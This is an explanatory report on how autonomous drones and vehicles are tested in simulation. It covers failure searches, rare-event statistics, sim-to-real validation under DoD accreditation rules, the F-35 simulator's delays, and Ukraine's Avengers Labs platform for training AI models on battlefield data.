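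A search like this can need thousands of slow simulations. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, reduced that number by using a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the simulator's results. They looked for arrangements of two obstacles that would bring a drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, which they classed as critical. They first simulated 2,716 randomly generated arrangements, of which 265, or about 10 per cent, were critical. They then trained a small neural network to predict the drone's closest approach from the size, position and angle of the obstacles. Their search program used this network to screen large numbers of new arrangements and simulated only the most promising ones. Of the 900 arrangements it was allowed to simulate, 375, or about 42 per cent, were critical.

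The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because the 900 guided runs depended on 2,716 earlier ones. The two percentages are also not strictly comparable, because the guided and random runs used different flight routes. The surrogate's typical error was 0.5 metres on the route it was trained on but 0.71 to 1.46 metres on the others, which is large relative to the 1.5-metre threshold. Varied obstacles did not produce equally varied flight paths, so many of the 375 cases may reflect the same weakness.

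Testers can also build their knowledge into a search. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) places one obstacle across the drone's path and a second close by at a right angle, forcing it into a risky S-shaped path.

A search for failures can vary commands and their timing as well as the scenery. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of search-and-rescue drones that used fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of varied inputs. The researchers varied when an operator tried to take control, when safeguards activated and, in some tests, how badly interference affected the sensors. Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 ended in failure, which the researchers grouped into 11 cases. Eight were real faults, and three were false alarms caused by a faulty oracle, the check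 that decides whether a test has passed. The drone's developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

In one of these faults, the drone could ignore an operator who tried to take control during take-off. It ignored every command sent within the first second. Between one and five seconds, the command failed in 65 per cent of runs, and after five seconds it always worked. A single test six seconds after take-off would have missed the fault.

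The team tried six of the eight faults on a real drone and reproduced four. In one flight, the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The two faults that the team could not reproduce both involved a virtual boundary around the flight area, which suggests that the simulator modelled the boundary badly. A failure found in simulation therefore needs investigation, because the fault may be in the simulator rather than the drone.

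### Why a search result is not a failure rate

Shrinah and colleagues' 42 per cent measures how well the search program picks difficult arrangements, not the chance that the drone will fly too close to an obstacle. Even the 10 per cent from the random runs does not predict how often this would happen in real flights, because the generator deliberately balanced different types of arrangement instead of matching how often each type occurs in any real place.

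In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of it. In each run, they added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. When they drew the errors at random from an assumed distribution, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

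They then used adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses the errors. The agent was rewarded for causing collisions with errors that were as likely as possible under the assumed distribution. After training, it caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. Another search method, which trained a generative model to produce more varied failures, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, or about 3 per cent. The truck's software was the same throughout, so the differences between the collision rates of 0, 3 and 95 per cent came from the choice of method.

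The number of failures is also a poor measure of how many weaknesses a system has. The agent tended to find one pattern and repeat it, so its hundreds of collisions may have only a few causes. The researchers judged that braking could not physically have prevented four of the other method's nine collisions, and that the planner was at fault in the remaining five.

Adaptive stress testing uses likelihood only to rank failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the method to ships, explains that the probabilities of the disturbances can come from expert judgement or from data. The most likely failure may still be extremely rare, and thousands of individually unlikely failures can be common when taken together. A search that finds no failures does not prove that they are rare, because the program may have searched the wrong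 scenarios.

### What a clean record proves

Monte Carlo simulation is the direct way to estimate how often failures occur. Testers draw scenarios at random in the proportions expected in service, run them, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that this is inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. If a drone crashes on one flight in 10,000, then 1,000 simulated flights will probably include no crashes and give an estimated rate of zero.

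Zero failures do not prove a zero failure rate, but they do limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one run succeeds is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

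p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 1 per cent, and after 30,000 it is about 0.01 per cent. If the rate were any higher, testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The exact formula gives almost the same answers. *R-BED* (2026) calculates that it takes 29 failure-free runs to show a rate below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

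These limits can still allow frequent failures when a system is used heavily. A rate of 0.01 per cent is one failure in 10,000 missions, so an army flying 500 missions a day could expect a failure every 20 days. If testers do see failures, they need many more runs to measure the rate precisely. A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) implies that measuring a rate of about 1 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,600 random runs.

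The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate in a simulator. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that treating several pages of one bank statement as independent trials can make a result look much more certain than it is. Likewise, a tester might produce 30,000 drone runs by making 1,000 small variations of each of 30 landscapes. If the landscape largely determines whether the drone fails, the test has little more than 30 independent cases. The upper limit is then closer to 10 per cent than to 0.01 per cent.

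The limit also applies only to the simulated world. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 collision-free runs imply a collision rate below about 0.15 per cent, but only for that cut-in manoeuvre and the assumed position errors. The researchers chose the error distribution to represent the worst errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring errors on a real sensor. This is sensible, because a sensor that met the specification should do at least as well, but it makes the result conditional on the specification.

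### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes it cheaper to estimate the rate of rare failures. Testers run the difficult scenarios more often than they occur in service, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all failed runs, of p(x)/q(x)

Here n is the total number of runs, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in service, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

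Suppose scenes with netted trucks at dusk make up 1 per cent of those the drone will meet in service, and testers use such scenes in 500 of 1,000 runs. Each run is weighted by its scene type's share in service divided by its share in the test, which gives 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for these runs and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the others. The drone fails in 100 of the 500 runs with netted trucks at dusk and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 10 per cent, but the estimated rate in service is (100 × 0.02)/1,000, or 0.2 per cent. With random sampling, 1,000 runs would include only about ten such scenes and about two failures, too few for a reliable estimate.

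The weights can also make the estimate fragile. One failure among the ordinary runs would add 1.98/1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, and double the estimate. None of the 500 ordinary runs failed, but by the 3/n rule that is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in ordinary scenes, three times the whole estimate. Testers should therefore report a range as well as the 0.2 per cent estimate.

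Testers also need to know roughly where the failures are before choosing what to oversample. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the systems that warn pilots of an approaching aircraft, says that a suitable test distribution can be hard to choose and describes a method that adjusts it over several rounds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with exploration to find the critical regions. Searching for failures can therefore help testers estimate how often they occur, if they then weight the results.

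Another approach breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose a simulated drone comes within 10 metres of a power line on one flight in ten. Testers generate more flights like those and find that one in ten comes within 5 metres. One in ten of those hits the line. The estimated collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving vehicles, says that practitioners already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many variables.

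All these estimates depend on the frequencies built into the simulator. If netted trucks at dusk actually make up 5 per cent of scenes instead of 1 per cent, the drone's estimated failure rate rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent, although the drone itself has not changed. If the simulator has no nets at all, weighting the results cannot account for any failures they cause.

### Civilians, operators and opponents

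All the failure counts above come from civilian drones and a civilian truck. The search procedures and the arithmetic carry over to military systems, but the failure rates do not, because the conditions differ too much. Sofia and colleagues argue that civilian test methods still need to be validated in adversarial conditions and with human-machine teams. They propose to begin adversarial testing in 2026–27, but do not expect to validate the full development loop with human-machine teams until 2029–30. Human behaviour is also the hardest part of the simulated world to model because people, unlike the weather, can react to being watched by a drone.

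Civilians may run, hide, wave or film when they hear a drone. A farmer may throw a tarpaulin over a tractor, making it look like a military vehicle under a camouflage net. Civilians also react to each other, so a simulator that moves each person separately may never produce a crowd fleeing down one road. Peacetime data on traffic and daily routines will not show how people behave after weeks of shelling. Testers can include many kinds of civilian behaviour to look for failures, but they have little basis for estimating how often each behaviour will occur.

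An operator who checks the drone's labels is part of the system. Suppose the drone mislabels one vehicle in 100 and a rested operator catches nine out of ten mistakes. One vehicle in 1,000 then keeps a wrong label. If the operator is tired, under fire and supervising several drones, and catches only six out of ten, four in 1,000 do. A constructive simulation may use the rested operator's catch rate because researchers can easily measure it. Chambers and colleagues varied the timing of operators' commands and exposed serious faults. But they drew the delays from ranges they had chosen, so their results do not show how often a real operator would trigger those faults.

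A test based on an opponent's past behaviour can favour the version of a system that does worse once the opponent adapts. For example, one version of the drone might find 90 per cent of trucks under trees and 40 per cent of trucks under nets, while a second finds 70 per cent under either. If the opponent has used trees 80 per cent of the time and nets otherwise, the first version finds 80 per cent of trucks overall, so the test favours it. But if the opponent notices that trucks under nets survive more often and moves them all there, the first version will find only 40 per cent, while the second will still find 70 per cent.

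In this case there is no fixed p(x) for the importance sampling formula, because how often the enemy uses nets depends on how well the drone finds them. It makes more sense to report a separate detection rate for each tactic, along with the worst of them, than a single average. Search-based testing suits the problem better, since the search program can choose the opponent's moves. Adaptive stress testing, for example, allows hostile actors among its disturbances. However, the program can use only the moves its designers gave it, and a real opponent may think of others. It can also be unrealistically good, because it may run thousands of trials against the drone and use scores that no enemy could see.

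### Real people and aircraft with simulated threats

Exercises that mix real and simulated elements can include some of the human behaviour that testers have to assume in a pure simulation. For example, a real drone could fly over an empty range while a computer inserts trucks into its camera images and the operator responds as usual. The wind, radio delay and operator's hesitation are real, but nobody has to drive a truck into danger or put a real obstacle in the drone's path. Birchler and colleagues describe a civilian version, world-in-the-loop simulation, which combines sensor data from real and simulated surroundings during drone tests.

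Like the YFQ-44A's shot at a digital target, this arrangement does not test recognition of real targets. Human participants also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. An experienced officer playing the opponent may invent a tactic that no programmer considered, but may also have habits and training that the real opponent does not share.

Testers can usually carry out far fewer of these exercises than simulated runs, and fifty flights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The exercises are more useful for measuring inputs for the simulation, such as how long operators take to reject a wrong label. Testers can then use these times in thousands of constructive runs.

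Civil aviation has used live flights and simulation together in this way. The developers of a collision avoidance system for airliners simulated large numbers of encounters, including near collisions. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they also flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft, which always stayed safely apart, and used the results to correct the simulation and improve the system. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic across the United States, which showed the developers that they still needed to change its alerts and adjust how it tracked other aircraft.

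## Deciding when a simulation can be trusted

An army that wants to rely on simulated tests needs an argument that connects the simulated drone to the real one. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The drone performed well in simulation.
2. The simulator matches reality in the respects that affect the result.
3. The tests covered the conditions in which the army will use the drone.

To conclude from simulation that a drone will perform well in service, developers need to show that it did well in the simulated tests, that the simulator matches reality, and that the tests covered the right conditions. They can establish the first by counting the drone's successes, but the other two are much harder to show.

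### Match and coverage

Simulators never match reality in every respect, but they only need to match it in the features that affect the result being tested. Flat green nets made the drone's simulated detection rate far too high, but they would make no difference to a test of its battery. Engineers can find out which features matter by varying them in the simulator. If thicker nets change the detection rate, the nets have to be modelled accurately. This method can't show whether a feature missing from the simulator matters.

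Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, review 235 studies of automated road vehicles and distinguish two ways in which a mismatch between simulation and reality can mislead testers. A simulator that is less demanding than reality creates false confidence because it fails to expose real failures. A simulator can also raise false alarms by producing failures that would not happen in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous because the missed failures may go unnoticed until a drone is in service.

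Matching averages can hide both problems. Suppose testers fly the drone through 100 scenes and run the same scenes in simulation, and it passes 90 each time. If all ten real failures happened in scenes that the drone passed in simulation, the simulator predicted none of them, and the ten simulated failures were false alarms. Testers can discover this only by comparing the results scene by scene.

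The simulated tests have to cover the conditions of use, and the live flights used to check the simulator have to cover the conditions in those tests. It is easy to do the first and neglect the second. An engineer can switch the simulated valley from summer to winter in a minute and run 10,000 flights there, but if every comparison with a real drone took place in summer, nobody knows whether the simulated winter is accurate. Relying on it is extrapolation, which means using a simulator outside the conditions in which someone has checked it.

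*Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) is unusually specific about the limits of its simulated tests of a drone that can hover and also fly like an aeroplane. The drone's aerodynamic parameters come mainly from hovering, and the researchers have low confidence in those for forward flight. They did not test the transition between hovering and forward flight, stalling, or the actual forces on the aircraft. A reader can therefore tell that a simulated success in forward flight deserves less trust than one in a hover, which a general claim of realism would not reveal.

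### The Pentagon's procedure

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.102, 2024) sets out a procedure for addressing these concerns. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced several memoranda from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees realistic testing. It applies when simulated results replace live data that an operational or live-fire test would otherwise need, so it covers a simulator used to evaluate the drone but not one used only to train it.

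The procedure starts with the simulation's intended use, which might be to estimate what share of trucks the drone finds over open farmland, by day, from heights of 50 to 150 metres. The programme also has to list improper uses, known limitations and the conditions that the tests will not vary.

Next, the service's operational test agency sets the criteria for accreditation, including how much uncertainty it will accept. The department leaves the figures to the agency, which might require simulated detection rates to be within five percentage points of live ones. The agency has to set the criteria at the beginning because, if it had already seen a difference of eight points, it might be tempted to decide that ten was close enough, especially if the programme was running late.

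Testers then compare live and simulated trials under matching conditions, spread over as much of the operating envelope as possible. If a real drone flies at 100 metres in low sun over six trucks, the simulated drone has to do the same. Testers also need to calculate in advance how many trials to run. Suppose the difference between live and simulated scores varies between flights with a standard deviation of 15 points. Testers would need about 20 matched flights to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of ten points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and a little over 70 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of five points. If a small trial finds no difference, it may therefore have had too few flights to detect one.

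The department wants testers to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they can vary the simulator's assumptions, compare it with a more detailed model, ask experts or test parts of the system separately. They may also extrapolate from physical laws, provided that they understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. For the drone, engineers could put a battery in a freezer and predict fairly well how long it would last in winter, but they have no comparable law for predicting how soldiers drape nets over trucks in the snow. Under the manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions but does not do so automatically, so much depends on the agency's judgement.

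Testers have to quantify two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as they add runs. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant but unknown error, and more runs do not reduce it. For example, 10,000 simulated flights might give an average detection rate of 84 per cent, with a statistical margin of only 0.4 points, even though the simulator overstates the rate by eight points. The department wants numerical estimates of both kinds even where nobody can compare the simulator with live data, and it permits rough estimates based on educated guesses. This is better than leaving the error out, but a numerical estimate of the error in the simulated winter would still be a guess.

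For programmes under DOT&E's oversight, the agency has to accredit the simulator before the "runs for record" (the simulated trials whose results will count in the evaluation), unless DOT&E grants a waiver. Throughout a programme, including after accreditation, engineers are supposed to predict the result of a live test, carry it out and use the difference to refine the simulator. They need to make the prediction first so that it can turn out wrong, because engineers can usually find some way to explain a result they have already seen.

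### Why a corrected simulator needs new data

The manual forbids testers from validating a simulator with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. This rule becomes important once engineers start correcting simulators with mission data.

The drone found 70 per cent of trucks in its first month of service, and its developers corrected the simulated nets in response. Suppose they adjusted the density of the nets until the old recognition model also found 70 per cent of the simulated trucks. The match would show only that they had tuned the density to produce that figure. The nets might still be too dense and too brightly lit, with the two errors cancelling out for that model. A retrained model might then find trucks under the simulated nets but miss them under the real ones.

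The developers have to hold some missions back for the comparison to be meaningful. They could correct the nets using missions that contained 120 of the 200 trucks and check the simulator against the missions with the other 80. They should divide the data by mission, because consecutive images of one truck are so similar that splitting them between the groups would mean checking the simulator against nearly the same data used to correct it. Holding data back makes the check less precise, because with only 80 trucks the margin of error on a detection rate of 70 per cent is about ten points either way.

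If the simulator fails the check and the developers adjust it again to fit those 80 trucks, they need new missions for the next check, because they have now used the held-back ones for fitting. They therefore need a record of which missions they used to fit each version of the simulator. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to keep live test data, and information describing them, for the life of the programme, which would make this record possible. The held-back missions test only the simulator, so developers need a separate, independent test set for the recognition model.

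Combat data, which the department also accepts for checking a simulator, are valuable because they show what the opponent actually does. But the manual calls for live data that testers can compare directly with simulated runs, and combat often does not provide them. Testers on a range know where every truck stands and how strong the jamming is, but after a battle they may know neither, so they cannot set up a matching simulated run without guessing. Combat records are probably most useful for revealing errors in a simulator, while range trials are better for measuring the size of those errors.

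### Combining live and simulated trials

Testers can also use matched trials to combine a few live flights with many simulated ones in a single estimate. One method uses a control variate, an easy-to-collect measurement that tends to rise and fall with one that is harder to collect. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to self-driving cars and a walking robot, using simulated results as the control variate.

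Suppose testers fly the drone 40 times, in conditions drawn at random from those they expect in service, and record the share of trucks it finds on each flight. They then simulate each of those flights, along with thousands more in conditions drawn the same way. The drone finds an average of 72 per cent of trucks on the live flights, 80 per cent in the simulations of those flights and 84 per cent in the additional simulations.

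The simulator is about eight points too generous, but it is still informative. The twins scored four points lower than the other simulated flights, which suggests that the 40 live flights happened to be harder than average. The testers therefore adjust the live average upwards:

adjusted estimate = live average + b × (average of additional simulated flights − average of twins)

The number b depends on the correlation between live and simulated scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none. If the correlation is 0.8 and both sets of scores vary by about the same amount, b is about 0.8. The estimate is then 72 + 0.8 × (84 − 80), or 75.2 per cent. The simulator's upward bias cancels out because it raises both simulated averages equally.

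The adjustment makes the estimate more precise. From the formula that Luo and colleagues derive for its variance, it follows that with a very large number of simulated flights, n live flights are worth as much as:

n / (1 − correlation²)

Forty live flights are equivalent to 40/(1 − 0.64), or about 111, if the correlation is 0.8, and to 40/(1 − 0.09), or about 44, if it is 0.3. The table also shows the 95 per cent margin of error, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across live flights.

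| Correlation | 40 live flights are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | ± 6.2 points |
| 0.3 | 44 | ± 5.9 points |
| 0.8 | 111 | ± 3.7 points |
| 0.95 | 410 | ± 1.9 points |

The correlation between simulated and live results limits how much simulation can help. With a correlation of 0.8, adding 400 simulated flights makes the 40 live flights as informative as about 96 live flights alone, and adding a million would raise that only to about 111.

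Testers also have to estimate the correlation from the same few pairs. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.8 measured on 40 pairs is consistent with a true value from about 0.65 to 0.89. The 40 live flights would then give as much precision as between 69 and 192 live flights without simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that margins of error calculated from control variates can miss the true average more often than they should when the sample is small. They use a related method whose margins remain valid for small samples.

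Rare failures are a different problem because the method estimates averages. If the drone never crashes in 40 live flights, the live results do not vary, and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Under the 3/n rule, which is much more sensible here, the crash rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

The method also does not help in conditions that nobody has tested live. Suppose all 40 live flights took place in summer and the army wants to know about winter. Testers run thousands of simulated winter flights, which average 60 per cent. The formula then gives 72 + 0.8 × (60 − 80), or 56 per cent, apparently with the same narrow margin as before. But the calculation assumes that live and simulated scores are related in winter as they were in summer, and the testers have no live winter flights to check this. The real drone might find only 30 per cent of trucks in the snow.

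Luo and colleagues say this assumes that the live and simulated cases all come from the conditions of intended use. They add that real tests often violate this assumption by concentrating on interesting or dangerous situations.

An older method uses the worst case instead of the average. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, search for the conditions in which a simulated robot does worst, and separately for those in which the simulated and real robots differ most. They then subtract the largest difference from the worst simulated result. If a simulated drone kept an average of 2 metres from obstacles in its worst conditions, and the average difference between simulated and real distances was never more than 0.5 metres, the real drone should average at least 1.5 metres. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic,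 but it too applies only to the conditions the researchers searched, and they measured the difference separately for each environment in which the robot walked.

### How large the gap is in tests

Measured correlations between simulated and real results range from almost perfect to too weak to be useful. For self-driving cars at intersections, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle. Adding simulated results made 138 real episodes as informative as 807 real episodes alone. The conditions were favourable because the simulator had reconstructed each scene from a recording of the real drive.

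For a four-legged robot trying to walk at a given speed, the correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, so the simulator saved essentially no real-world testing. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs of real and simulated results to train a program that predicted real errors from simulated ones and the robot's commands. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance of the final estimate by only about 6 per cent, because those 50 pairs could no longer count towards the estimate.

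Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. For one control policy, tested on different objects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of live trials needed by more than a quarter. For another, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent. When the researchers left out one position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared, although the robot and the simulator were the same. That position was difficult in both simulation and reality. The simulator had reproduced the large difference between it and the other three, but could not predict the smaller differences among them.

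Testers therefore cannot measure a simulator's correlation once and quote it for every setting. The drone's simulator might correctly show that trucks are harder to find in woods than in fields, which would produce a high correlation over mixed terrain. But it might be useless for predicting which woods are hardest. If the army sends the drone only to wooded areas, that correlation no longer applies.

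Much of the research on road vehicles does not measure the agreement between simulation and reality that testers need. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 132 compared simulation directly with reality. But only 61 reported measures from more than one of four groups (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A researcher can make simulated images look more like real ones without showing that a car that passes in simulation will also pass on the road. The review covers published civilian research, so companies and armed forces may have better unpublished evidence.

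Repeating simulated failures on a real vehicle is a more direct check. Chambers and colleagues reproduced four of six simulated faults in flight. This result measures false alarms, because the team chose cases in which the simulated drone had failed. To measure false confidence, they would also have had to fly a sample of the cases that the simulated drone had passed. They noticed in flight that the real drone often reacted to the virtual boundary earlier than expected. Two further faults went untested, one because the team could not easily control the satellite signals involved and the other because the test might have caused a crash. The risk of a crash is also likely to prevent live checks of many of the most dangerous failures.

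### The F-35's simulator

The F-35 fighter shows how long it can take to accredit a complex simulator, though it is a crewed aircraft, so its history is not evidence about autonomy. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly simulated F-35s against modern threats that are hard to reproduce on a test range. The programme needed 64 of these trials to finish initial operational testing, which had to precede a decision on full-rate production. Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing* reports that the trials were originally due to finish in September 2020.

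The trials finished three years late. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in its 2022 annual report, described steady progress and gave the programme's estimate that the trials would end in August 2023. DOT&E considered that date at risk because testers might find more deficiencies in the simulator and verification, validation and accreditation might take longer than planned. The 2023 chapter of the same title confirmed that further deficiencies had delayed the simulator. In September 2023 the programme certified the simulator as ready, on the test agency's recommendation, with 65 deficiencies still open. The programme planned to correct them before and during the simulator's use in testing Block 4, the aircraft's next major upgrade.

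Sixty-five deficiencies may be tolerable in such a large simulator, but their number matters less than whether any of them could have changed the result of a trial.

It is more troubling that the simulator's accreditation was finalised after the trials had ended. According to Military Times (2023), the trials and their initial validation both finished on 21 September. The Air Force's test agency announced in AFOTEC news that it had finalised the accreditation, with all 64 missions complete, and Aviacionline's *F-35 moves towards full-rate production after Joint Simulation Environment accreditation* (2023) reported this on 24 October. The 2024 manual, which did not exist at the time, calls for accreditation before the trials that count. The final step may have been a formality, given the agency's earlier recommendation. Still, an agency that already has the results of a long-delayed test is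 under more pressure to accept the simulator that produced them.

Using real pilots made one part of the validation easier because nobody had to model their decisions. Testers could also run an autonomous aircraft's real software in a simulator, but they would need to check the simulated sensor data more closely. A pilot may ignore a slightly unnatural edge around a simulated aircraft, but a recognition model may have learned to rely on it.

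The simulator also has to be updated as the aircraft changes. An earlier DOT&E report had concluded that testers could not adequately evaluate Block 4 without the Joint Simulation Environment, but that planning and funding for the programme's simulation work were incomplete. In its report for 2025, DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one further delivery of "F-35 In-a-Box", the software that represents the aircraft in the simulator, after a release due the following year. Without regular deliveries, pilots in the simulator would be testing older software than the real aircraft carries. Such a delay would be a bigger problem for testing an autonomous aircraft, because its software also makes the decisions that an F-35 leaves to its pilot.

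## How records of real missions become training data and new simulations

Once a system is in service, most of the new data for updating its software and simulator come from its missions. A flight by the reconnaissance drone produces camera video and a log of its position, speed, battery charge and commands. The log also contains every mark the recognition model made, with its confidence score. Another record shows what the operator did, such as rejecting a mark or ordering the drone home. Outcome reports may arrive days later, for instance when a patrol finds that an object marked as a tank was a tractor.

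### From the flight to a new model

Engineers first have to get the data off the drone. An hour of compressed video at 30 images a second might fill 3.6 gigabytes. Sending it over a 2-megabit-per-second radio link would take four hours, so the unit is better off bringing the memory card back by hand. If the drone crashes behind enemy lines, the engineers have only the data it transmitted before the crash.

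Next, the developers select images to label. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so they might keep one every two seconds, which leaves 1,800 from an hour of flight. At 20 seconds each, one person would need ten hours to label them. The developers might therefore choose only 300, including images where the operator overrode the drone, images where the model had low confidence, and a random sample that may include trucks the model missed. The selection affects what the model learns and can cause it to learn wrong patterns.

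Labelling needs rules because two people may disagree about whether to draw a box around a truck when only its bonnet is visible, or whether a burnt-out tank still counts as a tank. Operator overrides cannot replace labels, because an operator may reject a correct mark if another unit has already reported the vehicle. If developers treat every rejection as a recognition error, they will train the next model to ignore real tanks. Operators can prevent this by recording why they rejected a mark, but they may not have time under fire.

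To check the labels, a second person can label a sample of the same images without seeing the first person's work. Engineers also have to check that timestamps agree across the records. If the camera's clock is two seconds behind the log's, a drone flying at 10 metres a second will appear to have taken each picture 20 metres from where it did. After these checks, they add the new images to the old training data and retrain the model.

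Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, based on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders in Ukraine, suggests that preparing the data and training models on it are the hardest parts of this process. The interviewees consistently described battlefield data as uneven in quality, and the data are often scattered across units and databases. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that cleaning and labelling data and training the model always took the most time and money. He considered good labels far more important than a good model. The founder of a German company emphasized quantity more and said that his firm had trained its software on "millions" of videos. The two views are compatible, since a large collection helps most when its labels are consistent.

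### Ukraine opens its archive

Ukraine's pipeline is unusually well documented, though mostly by its own government. Its data collections began separately. In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. DroneXL (2024) reported that it was growing by about 6 terabytes a day. The defence ministry's innovation centre was then training a recognition model called Avengers for DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information.

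In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would build a system for allies to train AI models on its combat data. According to *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* (Hunder, 2026), he had described the data as one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. Ukraine was therefore offering the data partly as a bargaining asset, so its officials have a reason to advertise the data's value.

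The Cabinet approved the scheme on 12 March. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) reports that the prime minister called it an "experimental project". The same day, Fedorov announced that the ministry had created a platform with millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reports that the ministry was already using these data to train the networks that detect ground and air targets in DELTA.

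The ministry announced in August that it had given Ukrainian defence companies access to the platform, which is called Avengers Labs. Applicants must have no owners, managers or businesses tied to Russia, face no sanctions and stay out of occupied territory, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), citing the ministry, reported that by late September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models there and three resulting products were in use on the battlefield.

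Britain became the first foreign partner. On 24 August 2026, its prime minister and Ukraine's president signed the *Joint Declaration of Intent* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The two governments promise to respect each country's sovereignty over its data, apply export controls and begin with pilot projects. They also plan joint assurance, meaning they will cooperate on checking what they build. The declaration is explicitly not legally binding and leaves further arrangements to the following months.

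*New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes two of the first pilot projects. One uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases, and the other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. These projects have little to do with recognising tanks from the air, but *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a defence source confirmed Britain was also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

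In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially ones involving technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. LB.ua adds that companies must pass Ukrainian export-control procedures before getting access. In November, *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Украина.ру, named Denmark as a partner alongside Britain.

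### Five million frames or two million hours

Reports of the platform's size differ widely. The defence ministry reports 5 million annotated frames (single images), while *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports more than 2 million hours of footage, with over 5 terabytes added every day.

At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames is about 56 hours of continuous video, while 2 million hours is 180 billion frames. Both figures could be true if the 5 million frames are labelled images and the 2 million hours are raw footage. However, Reuters reported the same 2 million hours 18 months earlier for a different system, OCHI. OCHI had collected that footage in under three years, or roughly 2,000 hours a day, and at that rate would have had about 3 million hours by June 2026. The 2 million hours may therefore be an old OCHI figure attributed to the wrong system.

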